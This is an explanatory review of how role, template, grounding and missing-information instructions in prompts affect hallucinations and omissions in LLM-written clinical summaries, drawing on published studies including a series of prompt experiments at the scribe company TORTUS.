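# Persona and template prompts for accurate AI clinical summaries: evidence and limits

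## Clinical summaries, their errors and how the errors are counted

A clinical summary is a short document that a clinician, or a program working for one, writes from a consultation or a patient's record. Examples include the note a family doctor files after an appointment and the discharge summary a hospital sends to that doctor when a patient goes home. Most readers are clinicians, such as the doctor who sees the patient next, the pharmacist who checks the prescriptions, or the author six months later, who no longer remembers the visit. Some summaries are written in plain language for patients. Few of these readers go back to the full record, so most act on the summary alone.

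Large language models now draft many of these documents. In a clinic, an AI scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts the note) transcribes the speech and gives the model the transcript with a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. For a hospital stay, the model receives earlier notes, letters and test results instead of a transcript. The material a summary is supposed to reflect is called its source record. The model writes the summary a fragment of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. A false sentence can therefore read as fluently as a true one, and no step in this process checks finished sentences against the source record unless a developer adds one.

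Clinicians are supposed to catch errors in AI-written notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months. Among the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes unchanged.

Developers also try to prevent errors through the prompt. They commonly tell the model to act as a clinician, fill in fixed headings, use only information in the source record, and write a set phrase such as "not mentioned" when something is missing from it. Only testing can show whether these instructions reduce the number of invented and missing facts, and the results depend on what each study counts as an error.

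### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source record contradicts or does not support. It can still be true, because the summary is compared with the record and not with the patient. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two senior medical students check 100 discharge instructions that doctors had written for their patients. The students marked 286 hallucinations. The doctors probably did not make most of these up, because they knew their patients and the students saw only one section of each record.

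*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into four kinds. An invented consultation can illustrate all four. A woman has had a dry cough for three weeks. She takes ramipril for her blood pressure, is allergic to penicillin, and mentions that her son uses an inhaler. The doctor orders a chest X-ray.

- Fabrication: the note has "started doxycycline", though nobody mentioned an antibiotic.
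- Wrong negation: the note has "no known drug allergies".
- Wrong context: the note lists the son's inhaler among the patient's own medicines.
- Invented cause: the note has "cough due to ramipril", a link the doctor never made.

Real cases are similar. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary attributed a diabetes drug's dose increase to worsening control, but according to the record the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one. Studies label errors differently. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 reported a negative bedside examination as positive. Reviewers called this an "inaccuracy" and used "hallucination" for errors such as specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. The mix of error types also changes with the task. Fabrication was the most common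 type in the primary care notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used the same categories for a Japanese hospital's rehabilitation summaries, and 12 of the 19 hallucinations it found were errors of context.

### When the model makes a plausible guess

The ramipril sentence is the hardest to classify. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of ramipril, and a good doctor might well draw the same conclusion. Researchers disagree about whether such a statement is a hallucination.

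*AgenticSum* (2026) used a strict annotation prompt that treats the source document as the only truth and forbids clinical knowledge and plausible inference. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells clinical documentation software, argue for the opposite policy in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They had a language model judge notes from 100 consultations twice. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model accepted only what someone had explicitly said, and 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable medical inference. The second rate was close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. They worry that developers who penalise inference will produce notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

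Some of the extra errors counted under the strict rule were clearly the judge's mistakes. For example, the strict judge rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. The lenient judge also had a medical reference database and could look for support anywhere in the note, so the drop in counted errors can't be attributed to the change of definition alone. The lenient rule also allowed some odd additions, such as "consider GI referral if symptoms persist" in a plan where the doctor had mentioned no referral. The sample note printed with the study gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, a unit that multiplies years by packs a day, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years.

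The lenient rule can also mislead in studies of prompting. An instruction to use only what the record states forbids all guesses, including sensible ones. If sensible guesses are not counted as errors, a model that ignores the instruction can score as well as one that follows it. Later readers will assume that a diagnosis in a signed note is the doctor's own, even if the model added it.

### Omissions and severity

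An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source record that the summary leaves out. The definition is limited to relevant facts because every summary drops something, such as the greetings, repetitions and small talk in a consultation.

Researchers judge the relevance of missing information in different ways. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician whether the draft left out anything they would have included. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counted missing information only if it was necessary for safe and effective care. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted a source sentence as an omission if it was important and the summary did not cover it, even in paraphrase. They had a language model label the sentences, with a human-written summary as its guide to importance.

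The omission rate was much higher where summaries were shorter relative to their sources. For conversations between doctors and patients, where summaries were a little over half as long as the source, 11.4% of source sentences were omissions. For one hospital's discharge records, which averaged 358 sentences and were about ten times as long as their summaries, the share was 61%. Any summary of 36 sentences seems unlikely to hold everything that counts as important under this definition, so the 61% probably reflects the length limit at least as much as the model's choice of content.

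Researchers also rate errors by severity. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Taylor and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer scored 1, a false statement that the patient had diabetes scored 4, and a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin scored 5. About 5% of the notes they checked contained an error at level 4 or 5.

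### One set of notes, several error rates

Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the notes (1.47%) and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcripts (3.45%). Because transcripts are much longer than notes, omissions outnumbered hallucinations by more than these percentages suggest, about nine to one. Hegselmann and colleagues mark individual phrases, so one sentence can contain several errors, and report the average number of errors per summary. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (2026) breaks each note into single facts. Taylor and colleagues count notes with at least one error, and found omissions in 18% of them and hallucinations in 11.5%.

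Suppose a scribe writes 100 notes of 40 sentences each, and 40 of the 4,000 sentences contain a hallucination. Twenty-seven notes have one such sentence, five have two and one has three. The 40 sentences contain 50 false phrases in total, and six notes contain a major error.

| What the study counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a hallucination | 40 of 4,000 | 1% |
| False phrases per note | 50 in 100 notes | 0.5 |
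| Notes with any hallucination | 33 of 100 | 33% |
| Notes with a major hallucination | 6 of 100 | 6% |

The 1% of sentences and the 33% of notes are both accurate error rates, so a vendor could advertise the lower figure and a critic could quote the higher one. The gap between them is roughly what chance would produce. If each sentence independently has probability p of being false, a note of n sentences contains at least one false sentence with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.01 and n at 40, this probability is 33%. Doubling the note length would raise it to 55% with the same accuracy per sentence. If errors cluster in a few bad notes, the share of affected notes is lower.

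The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would affect about 35% of notes if the errors fell at random. Bedi and colleagues quote hallucination rates from 1–2% of sentences in one study to 42% of summaries in another, and this difference in units may explain much of the gap.

Error rates also depend on how strict the reviewer is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, searched the notes of three commercial scribes for errors and had language models try to refute each candidate error. Their main result was that 31.3% of notes contained a verified failure, but on a sample of the same notes the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they applied. Several searches could also find the same mistake, and by one grouping the 618 verified findings came down to about 265 distinct errors. Two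 published rates are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same unit, definition and standard of review, which they rarely do. Comparing two prompts within one study avoids most of these problems.

### Why word overlap misses these errors

Counting errors by hand is slow. Hegselmann's annotators needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary. Many researchers therefore use automatic scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words or word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written reference. *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, a systematic review of 37 studies, found that these scores dominated the field.

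The simplest version of ROUGE can score a wrong summary above a correct one, because it combines the share of reference words found in the summary with the share of summary words found in the reference. Suppose the reference is "The patient has no chest pain and takes aspirin daily." A summary that repeats this sentence without the word "no" scores 0.95 out of 1, while "Denies chest pain; on aspirin once a day", which is correct, scores 0.33. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a real one-word error, in which an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate".

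The systematic review included an experiment in which overlap scores fell when the researchers deleted or altered content, but also when they only reworded it. A low score can therefore reflect either a dangerous change or a harmless one.

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, never with the source record, and the reference may itself be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A model that imitates such references will score well partly by copying their faults. Something like this seems to have happened in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues. An older model they had trained on some 80,000 doctor-written summaries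 scored higher than GPT-4 on ROUGE, but the two annotators rated GPT-4 higher on all five qualities they judged, including consistency with the record.

### How far experts agree

That leaves human judgement, and experts do not always agree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Researchers at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium measured how much clinicians agree when they judge AI summaries. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 clinicians from three hospitals and two associations of general practitioners each judged the same 30 summaries, which GPT-4o had written from Dutch discharge letters using a single prompt. They answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about content. For content, 78% of the answers were favourable,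 15.6% indicated missing information and 3.1% indicated hallucination.

Across all pairs of raters, the median kappa was 0.36 and the lowest was 0.07. When the clinicians also had to name the type of content error, a multi-rater kappa was 0.22. Raw agreement was higher, with 84% of raters giving the same answer to the median content question, but raters will often agree by chance when most answers are "yes".

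The study also reports an intraclass correlation, a different measure of reliability, of 0.945, which seems to contradict the low agreement between individual raters. It attributes the high figure to the layout questions, where nearly everyone said yes, but that can only be part of the explanation, since the content questions alone still gave 0.908. The figures are consistent if the high one describes the average verdict of the whole panel. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, 31 raters who agree individually at only 0.36 produce an average with a reliability of about 0.95. A panel of 31 may therefore be reliable even though any one member is not, and studies of prompts usually have one to three raters.

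Raters disagreed most about medication. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not the discharge list, and GPT-4o labelled it "unchanged". Some raters called this a hallucination and others did not. Other disagreements arose partly because the prompt asked for "temporary medication", which the clinicians interpreted in different ways.

Smaller studies had similar results. Hegselmann's two annotators had trained together on a written protocol, yet only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries were marked by both before they discussed them. Agreeing on severity is no easier, although written criteria seem to help. In Fox and colleagues' work on omissions, two language models grading the importance of the same details without a rubric reached a kappa of just 0.18. With a rubric, a different pair of models and a larger set of details, kappa was 0.66. Two clinicians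 who used that rubric on separate samples matched its grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were within one grade in the rest.

Researchers who compare prompts can reduce the effect of differences in rater strictness by having the same people mark every version without knowing which is which. A harsh rater then marks every version harshly, so the difference between versions can still be meaningful even where the absolute error rate means little. Hegselmann and colleagues used this approach for their five models, shuffling each patient's summaries before the annotators saw them.

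## What the role, the template and the grounding instructions are meant to do

A fair comparison can show that one prompt leads to fewer errors than another, but explaining the difference requires some idea of what each instruction does to the model. The probability of each possible next word fragment depends on the source record, the instructions and the words already written, so the probability of a whole note made of the fragments w₁ to wₙ is a product:

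P(note) = P(w₁ | record, instructions) × P(w₂ | record, instructions, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | record, instructions, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A written instruction changes the probability of each continuation but does not rule any out. Suppose the model has written "On examination," in a note about a visit where nobody examined the patient. The next words will be "chest clear" with a probability of 70% or "not performed" with a probability of 30%, and an extra instruction would change these to 55% and 45%. If the developer has set the model to always choose the most likely continuation, it will still write "chest clear" in every such note. If the model picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the error rate falls from 70% to 55%. The same instruction could therefore look useless in one study and helpful in another. Earlier words also matter, because the note would not have needed a finding if the model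 had not written "On examination,".

### The role instruction

In theory, the instruction "You are a general practitioner" makes the note more like the general practitioners' documents in the model's training data, although it adds no information about the patient. For example, "bringing up green stuff" becomes "productive cough". The role may also affect which details the note includes. A doctor's note about a cough usually covers its duration, smoking and breathlessness, so the model may become less likely to leave these out.

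Doctors' notes are also full of stock phrases, such as "chest clear" in notes about coughs. A role instruction could make a model more likely to write that phrase even when nobody listened to the chest. Fox and colleagues found this kind of mistake in two of the three commercial scribes they audited, which had documented a physical examination after telephone consultations by rewriting the patient's history as examination findings. They compared products rather than prompts, so we can't tell from their audit whether a role instruction contributed.

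Stock phrases can also get into the plan, the last part of a SOAP note (a visit note divided into subjective, objective, assessment and plan). A prompt printed in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a study of small models for clinical documentation, tells the model not to put "standard SOAP boilerplate" in the plan unless that specific action was discussed in the dialogue. Its examples include "continue to monitor", a follow-up in some number of weeks, and a specialist referral "if needed". The prompt calls such phrases fabrications even when they sound clinically plausible.

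### The template

A template should reduce omissions. Without headings, the model can end the note at any point instead of starting a new subject, so it may leave out a fact that the record mentions only once in passing. The heading "Allergies:" makes words about allergies much more likely to come next, which makes anything in the record about allergies relevant.

A study by Fox and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. When they had language models check finished notes, the models did poorly if simply asked whether anything was missing. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The study tested checking rather than writing, and a template lists topics rather than facts, but a template also gives the model something specific to look for.

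A template also has two predictable drawbacks. The model may omit a fact that doesn't fit under any of the headings, and it may write something under a heading even when the record has nothing to put there.

### Pressure to fill empty fields

Many developers turn the template into a schema, a machine-readable form whose named fields the model must fill. Software can enforce a schema by preventing the model from generating text that would break the format. A schema is therefore stronger than a written instruction, but it controls only the format of the answer. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* describes a project to extract data from medicine leaflets. The format-constrained fields showed no format deviations, but in early tests the model had produced dosage instructions for age groups that the leaflet did not cover.

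If a field is required and the record lacks the information for it, the model still has to write something. Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a guide for developers, says the model then answers "mainly based on the data it was trained on". OpenAI's *Structured outputs* similarly warns of hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. Both companies let developers permit an empty value, called null, which is especially important with OpenAI's feature because developers have to mark every field as required.

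Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured the pressure directly by asking 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models could see that the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but they couldn't see the replies, so any description of the reaction was an invention. The question and the input stayed the same across three answer formats: prose, a form whose fields accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, and a form with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of five models invented an answer.

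| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused the form) |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a form can cause a model to invent answers. With required fields, ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time. The form doesn't explain much of this for most of the small models, because seven of the nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) also invented an answer in at least 88% of the prose trials. The "insufficient evidence" option worked for GPT-5.5 and helped Gemma 4 26B somewhat, but the other open-weight models almost never used it. Haiku avoided inventions by refusing to fill in the form, which in a clinic would leave the doctor without a draft.

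Usman also tried something close to a grounding instruction, telling the models not to infer people's reactions and to say plainly when data were missing. When the models answered in prose, on an earlier version of the task, this cut inventions from 39% to 4%. When they had to fill in required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models, although he ran only ten trials per model. Phi-4, however, went from inventing every answer to leaving every field null. A developer who moves a working prompt from prose to a schema may therefore lose the benefit of its grounding instruction without noticing.

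The type of field also matters. In a second task, the models had to describe a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 picked the customer's mood from a fixed menu in all 20 trials, but it never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the free-text field. Headings in clinical notes mostly take free text, so the pressure to invent an answer may be weaker there than in a yes/no box for allergies. Usman expects medical records to give the same results but did not test them.

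The clinical evidence is mixed. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, a study of blood clot risk, a model marked a patient as confined to bed for more than 72 hours based on entries about dressing and elevating a limb, although the record did not document the patient's activity. But *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data* reports only 21 false-positive extractions in 864 cases when Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in fields from synthetic breast cancer reports.

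Indrakanti, Heierle and colleagues also found little sign of it in *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o* (2025). They had GPT-4o prepare summaries for 70 patients at University Hospital Basel. In the section on aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), the model correctly treated 275 items as absent from the record and gave incorrect information for ten. Their prompt combined a role, a clinician-designed template, worked examples, a request to check the output and an instruction to copy the reports' exact wording. They tested no other prompt, so their study can't show whether any one of these kept the error count low.

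### The grounding instruction and the missing-information flag

The instruction "Use only what the transcript states" should make the model less likely to add details from its training data. But it is only text in the prompt, and no part of the system compares the finished sentences with the record. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), a study of case reports on sarcoma, a type of cancer, describes a system that does check its output. The model must support every non-empty answer with a quotation, and a program rejects the answer if the quotation does not occur in the source. After three failed attempts, the program omits the field and logs the error. This check confirms that the quoted words are in the source, but not that they support the answer.

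Grounding also does not prevent errors that come from outdated information in the record. In Basel, the model sometimes took an aneurysm's size from an older report, and in two cases it listed a drug as current although a report had marked it "to be stopped".

A missing-information flag gives the model a truthful way to fill an empty field. Including the exact phrase in the prompt also makes the model more likely to write it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the prompt for writing SOAP notes has the model insert "N/A" wherever the transcript lacks the information for a subsection. That wording could be clearer, since "N/A" can mean either "not available" or "not applicable", and a doctor reading it may not know whether anyone asked the question. A developer can also remove the field. The telehealth scribe in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces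 Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) does not generate the objective section, where examination findings would go.

### One consultation, four prompts

An invented telephone consultation shows how the instructions might interact. A 58-year-old man has had a cough with green phlegm for ten days but no fever. He says he is "down to five a day", meaning cigarettes, and is the only carer for his wife, who has dementia. The doctor thinks the infection is probably viral, prescribes no antibiotics and tells him to ring back if he becomes breathless. Nobody examines him or mentions allergies.

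Each of the four prompts is a request for a summary of the transcript. The first adds "You are a general practitioner". The second also has a template with headings for the complaint, smoking, allergies, examination, assessment and plan. The third adds "Use only what the transcript states", and the fourth adds "Write 'not mentioned' where the transcript is silent". The outputs below are illustrations and did not come from a real model. H marks a hallucination and O marks an omission.

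| Content | Role | Role and template | With grounding added | With flag added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Productive cough for ten days, no fever | Same | Same | Same |
| Smoking | Absent (O) | Five cigarettes a day | Five cigarettes a day | Not mentioned (H, O) |
| Allergies | Absent | No known allergies (H) | None reported (H) | Not mentioned |
| Examination | Chest clear (H) | Chest clear (H) | Chest clear (H) | Not mentioned |
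| Assessment | Probably viral | Same | Same | Same |
| Plan | No antibiotics; rest and fluids (H); ring back if breathless | Same (H) | No antibiotics; ring back if breathless | Same as with grounding |
| Home situation | Sole carer for his wife | Absent (O) | Absent (O) | Absent (O) |

The template restores the smoking history but leaves out the man's caring duties, which would matter if he had to go into hospital. It also adds a false statement about allergies, which could become a major error if another doctor relied on it when prescribing penicillin. Grounding removes the stock advice about rest and fluids, because a plan can be shorter, but "chest clear" remains because the examination heading still needs an entry. "None reported" is literally true, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the doctor had asked.

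The flag corrects both fields but creates a new error. The man never said the word "cigarettes", and the model now writes that smoking did not come up. This omission is also a hallucination because it makes a false statement about the consultation.

If each false field counts as one mistake, the four notes have three, four, three and two mistakes. A researcher who compared only the first and last prompts would see a small improvement but not learn that the flag had corrected an allergy error the template had caused. Without the template, the flag might have corrected few errors, so its measured benefit depends on the other instructions in the prompt.

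### How the instructions can fail

Instructions can contradict each other. A template that requires an examination finding conflicts with a grounding instruction if there was no examination. The "not mentioned" flag resolves this only if the prompt makes clear that it is an acceptable entry. An expert role may encourage the model to use clinical judgement when the grounding instruction forbids it, and in some experiments, giving models a role made them worse at following their other instructions. These conflicts are easy to introduce by accident, and the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested at TORTUS, an AI scribe company, included contradictory wording.

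A model may fail to use a flag when information is missing, as happened with a placeholder in surgical discharge letters in Heidelberg, or may flag something as missing that the record does contain. False flags are most likely where the record only implies a fact. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, models sometimes missed diabetes when a note recorded regular metformin use without naming the disease. The study counted these as errors, but under a strict grounding instruction "diabetes: not mentioned" would be the correct answer. A prompt that uses a flag therefore has to specify how much the model may infer from the record.

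The wording of the rest of the prompt also affects when a model reports that a note doesn't mention something. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran three versions of a prompt on the same hospital discharge summaries. Each version asked for the same 17 facts and allowed the answers "yes", "no" (the note explicitly rules it out) and "not documented". In 68.6% of the disagreements, one version led to "no" and another to "not documented", which is the difference between "no allergies" and "nobody mentioned allergies". Only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

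The remaining 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented". These are more worrying because, unless the note is ambiguous, either the "yes" is an unsupported claim or the "not documented" is a false flag. Murin had no human answers to compare with, so how often each error occurred is unknown. The larger model was no more consistent on the three-way choice, with a median kappa between prompts of 0.68 against 0.69 for the smaller one. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.81, so the larger model was more consistent about whether a fact was present, but not about whether it was denied or not mentioned.

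Instructions may also lose influence when the input is long. A grounding instruction is one sentence, while a hospital record can run to thousands of words, many of them in stock phrases from earlier notes that the model could copy. In the Basel results, summaries of earlier scans became less useful as they grew longer, but this decline isn't evidence that the instructions lost influence. The clinicians were marking what was relevant to the coming appointment and often considered older scans irrelevant, so even a model that followed every instruction perfectly would have shown the same decline.

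### What published advice recommends, and on what evidence

Advice for clinicians on writing prompts is easy to find, but little of it comes from experiments on errors in summaries. In *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend five principles: being explicit and specific, giving relevant context, refining the prompt repeatedly, attending to ethics, and following current evidence. These principles, which they derived from a literature review and their own practice, do not include giving the model a role.

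One of their examples shows why a grounding instruction might be needed. It is a prompt for a summary of a pneumonia patient's history and treatment, with one sentence of facts: his age and sex, two chronic conditions, a five-day stay, two antibiotics and an oxygen level. The output they describe includes "tailored discharge instructions". The prompt doesn't include what the patient was told to do after leaving hospital, so the model would have to draw on general medical knowledge to write those instructions. That may be acceptable for a first draft by a doctor who knows the patient, but the instructions would be hallucinations under the definition used for summaries.

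Denham, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Surgery*, give surgeons a similar list, for which they cite earlier prompting advice, and add a role, such as "assume the role of an experienced surgical attending". Elsewhere they support role-playing with a study of answers to common patient questions about knee replacement. The model is supposed to use its medical knowledge to answer such questions, but in a summary that knowledge can lead to unsupported statements.

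The firmest recommendation comes from Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes. They write that a prompt should "at minimum" define a clinical role, explicit classification criteria and the output format. They demonstrated their method on synthetic notes with two classification tasks, one about self-harm and the other about patients not taking antipsychotic drugs. The model did not write notes in either task. The benefits they highlight came from a more capable model, a fixed output format and a graded rating scale, not from the role.

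## Primary care notes: eighteen prompt experiments at TORTUS

TORTUS is a British company that sells an AI scribe to general practices and hospitals. In May 2025, Asgari and colleagues, who all worked there, published 18 experiments, most of them on how to get accurate notes from GPT-4. Doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence, which the researchers believe was the largest manual evaluation of its kind. Nearly all the prompts contained a role, a template, a grounding instruction and a missing-information flag.

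Some prompts led to far fewer omissions than others. However, the researchers never removed the role, the template or the grounding instruction to test its effect, so their results can't show what each one contributes.

### How the doctors counted errors

The transcripts came from *PriMock57*, a public collection of staged consultations. Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) recorded seven clinicians talking to 57 actors over telemedicine software. Each actor had studied a card with a patient's history and symptoms, for complaints such as urinary infections and migraine. The consultations averaged nine minutes and about 1,500 words. The clinicians couldn't touch their patients, so there would often have been little to write under examination findings.

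Asgari and colleagues used 25 of these transcripts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one note per transcript, with its settings fixed so that it nearly always chose the most likely next word. The researchers loaded the notes into CREOLA, a platform they had built for this purpose. For each sentence in a note, the software highlighted the closest matches in the transcript, and a doctor decided whether the transcript supported the sentence. The doctor also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out.

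At least two doctors reviewed each note, for £5 a note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. TORTUS recruited 50 doctors, so the average doctor reviewed about 18 notes, fewer than the 25 in a single experiment. Different doctors will therefore often have marked the notes from different prompts, and if some doctors were stricter than others, that could look like a difference between the prompts. The senior clinician's review should have reduced this problem but probably didn't remove it.

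The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences as hallucinations and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences as omissions. Across the 450 notes, that is an average of about 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note.

| Error | Total | Average per note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 0.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.80 |
| Major omissions | 286 | 0.64 |

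One major hallucination was an urgent referral to the emergency department that did not appear in the transcript. Another was the sentence "No other significant symptoms" in the note of a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot. The major omissions included a two-pack-a-day smoking habit in a patient with chest pain and a doctor's instruction to ring straight back if a pregnancy test was positive.

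These averages combine different kinds of notes. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes. Experiment 18 used notes from another public collection. Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) explain in *ACI-BENCH* that software drafted those notes, experts rewrote them, and annotators marked unsupported passages for removal. The other 16 experiments, with 400 notes, tested TORTUS's prompts. One of these, experiment 5, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without it, the overall average falls from 0.42 to 0.32 hallucinations per note, and the average for major hallucinations falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

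### What the prompts contained

The prompt for experiment 3 contains all four instructions. The role is "You are a highly accurate medical office assistant drafting documentation for a physician". The grounding instruction is "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". The flag is the phrase "NOT MENTIONED", which the model must return "if nothing is mentioned". The template's headings run from the reason for the appointment to the follow-up. The prompt also includes a warning that "every decision you take is life or death and must be 100% accurate".

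The role is clerical, but the same prompt tells the model to write in the first person as the physician. The other prompts vary the job title, as the table shows.

| Experiments | Document | Role | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14 | SOAP note | Medical office assistant | Yes |
| 3, 5, 15 | Note with custom headings | Highly accurate medical office assistant | Yes |
| 6, 9, 10, 11 | Schema for a GP record system | Highly accurate medical officer | Yes |
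| 12 | Letter to a colleague | Medical office assistant | No |
| 13 | SOAP note, then a letter | Medical office assistant, then medical assistant | Yes |
| 16 | SOAP note by a new template method | Medical assistant | Yes |

All 16 prompts had a role, a grounding instruction and a set order of contents, so the effect of including any of them is unknown. Only the prompt for experiment 12 lacked a flag, but it also asked for a "jovial and professional letter" with explanations for a ten-year-old, so the flag's effect cannot be isolated. "Medical officer" can mean a doctor, but the title's effect cannot be separated from the schema's because TORTUS used the two only together.

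Asgari and colleagues write that they aimed to change only one parameter at a time. They count the whole prompt as one parameter, like the choice of model or the number of reviewers, so a researcher could rewrite every line of a prompt and still have changed only one. This is a reasonable way to choose between finished products, but it can't separate the effects of different instructions.

### The prompts with fewer omissions

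The table gives the error counts for five of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: custom headings | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
| 8: SOAP note with new style rules | 8 (1 major) | 10 | 74 |
| 5: facts extracted first | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
| 6: first schema prompt | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: last schema prompt | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

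TORTUS has publicised its comparison of experiments 3 and 8 more than any other. Major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Asgari and colleagues also note in a September 2024 preprint that minor hallucinations rose from five to seven, so the total number of hallucinations hardly changed.

The two prompts differ in at least seven ways:

- Experiment 8 dropped the words "highly accurate" from the role.
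- It dropped the "life or death" warning.
- It dropped a rule against linking a condition to a cause unless the physician had done so.
- It used different headings and described what belonged under most of them.
- It let the model leave out a section when the transcript had nothing for it.
- It added "unknown" as a possible status for each entry in the list of medical problems.
- It had ten style rules instead of three.

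The first three changes weakened the language about the role and grounding, so those instructions probably don't explain the improvement. The new headings and style rules are more plausible explanations for the fall in omissions. Experiment 3's prompt had only a heading for family and social history, while experiment 8's specified smoking, alcohol, drug use and occupation. The style rules included "Always document if drug allergies are present or not", and others required doses, quantities and important negative findings. Smoking and allergies are among the researchers' examples of major omissions, so these lines may have worked as a checklist.

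Asgari and colleagues describe the "unknown" option as an instruction for cases where information was missing from the transcript, but the prompt applies it only to whether a problem is active, suspected, confirmed or past. Both prompts already included the general flag, "NOT MENTIONED".

Experiment 8 also gives the model two incompatible instructions for missing information, to write "NOT MENTIONED" and to leave the section out. If the note has no allergies section, the reader can't tell whether nobody discussed allergies or the model missed them. Letting the model leave sections out may have reduced inventions because it no longer had to fill empty fields, but writing "NOT MENTIONED" could have had the same effect, and the researchers didn't test the two instructions separately.

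Experiments 1 and 8 make a cleaner comparison. Experiment 1 used a SOAP prompt that was already in TORTUS's product. Experiment 8 had the same role, grounding instruction, flag and headings, and mainly added the style rules and the "unknown" option. Both major and minor omissions fell, but hallucinations rose slightly, and most of those in experiment 8 were minor.

Experiment 3 was a weaker baseline. The researchers reused its prompt in experiment 15 to get a note full of errors to correct, which they call a "Bad SOAP" note. Some of the improvement from experiment 3 to experiment 8 may reflect how poor that prompt was.

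Omissions fell most with the schema. In experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, GPT-4 had to list the patient's problems and fill in the same fields for each one, so that the output would fit EMIS, a record system common in British general practice. Between the first and last versions, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor omissions from 130 to 54. Hallucinations fell from four to three.

The role, the grounding instruction and the flag were the same in both versions, so none of them alone can explain the fall. The last version added 12 writing rules, most of them the same as in experiment 8, and allowed only four headings. It also replaced a request to capture every problem with a request for the key clinical ones. The earlier version missed more, even though it asked for every problem. A list of particular facts to include may work better than a general request for completeness.

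Outsiders can't check this in detail because the researchers also changed the schema's field descriptions, which they did not publish. As a result, the printed prompts for experiments 9 and 10 are identical.

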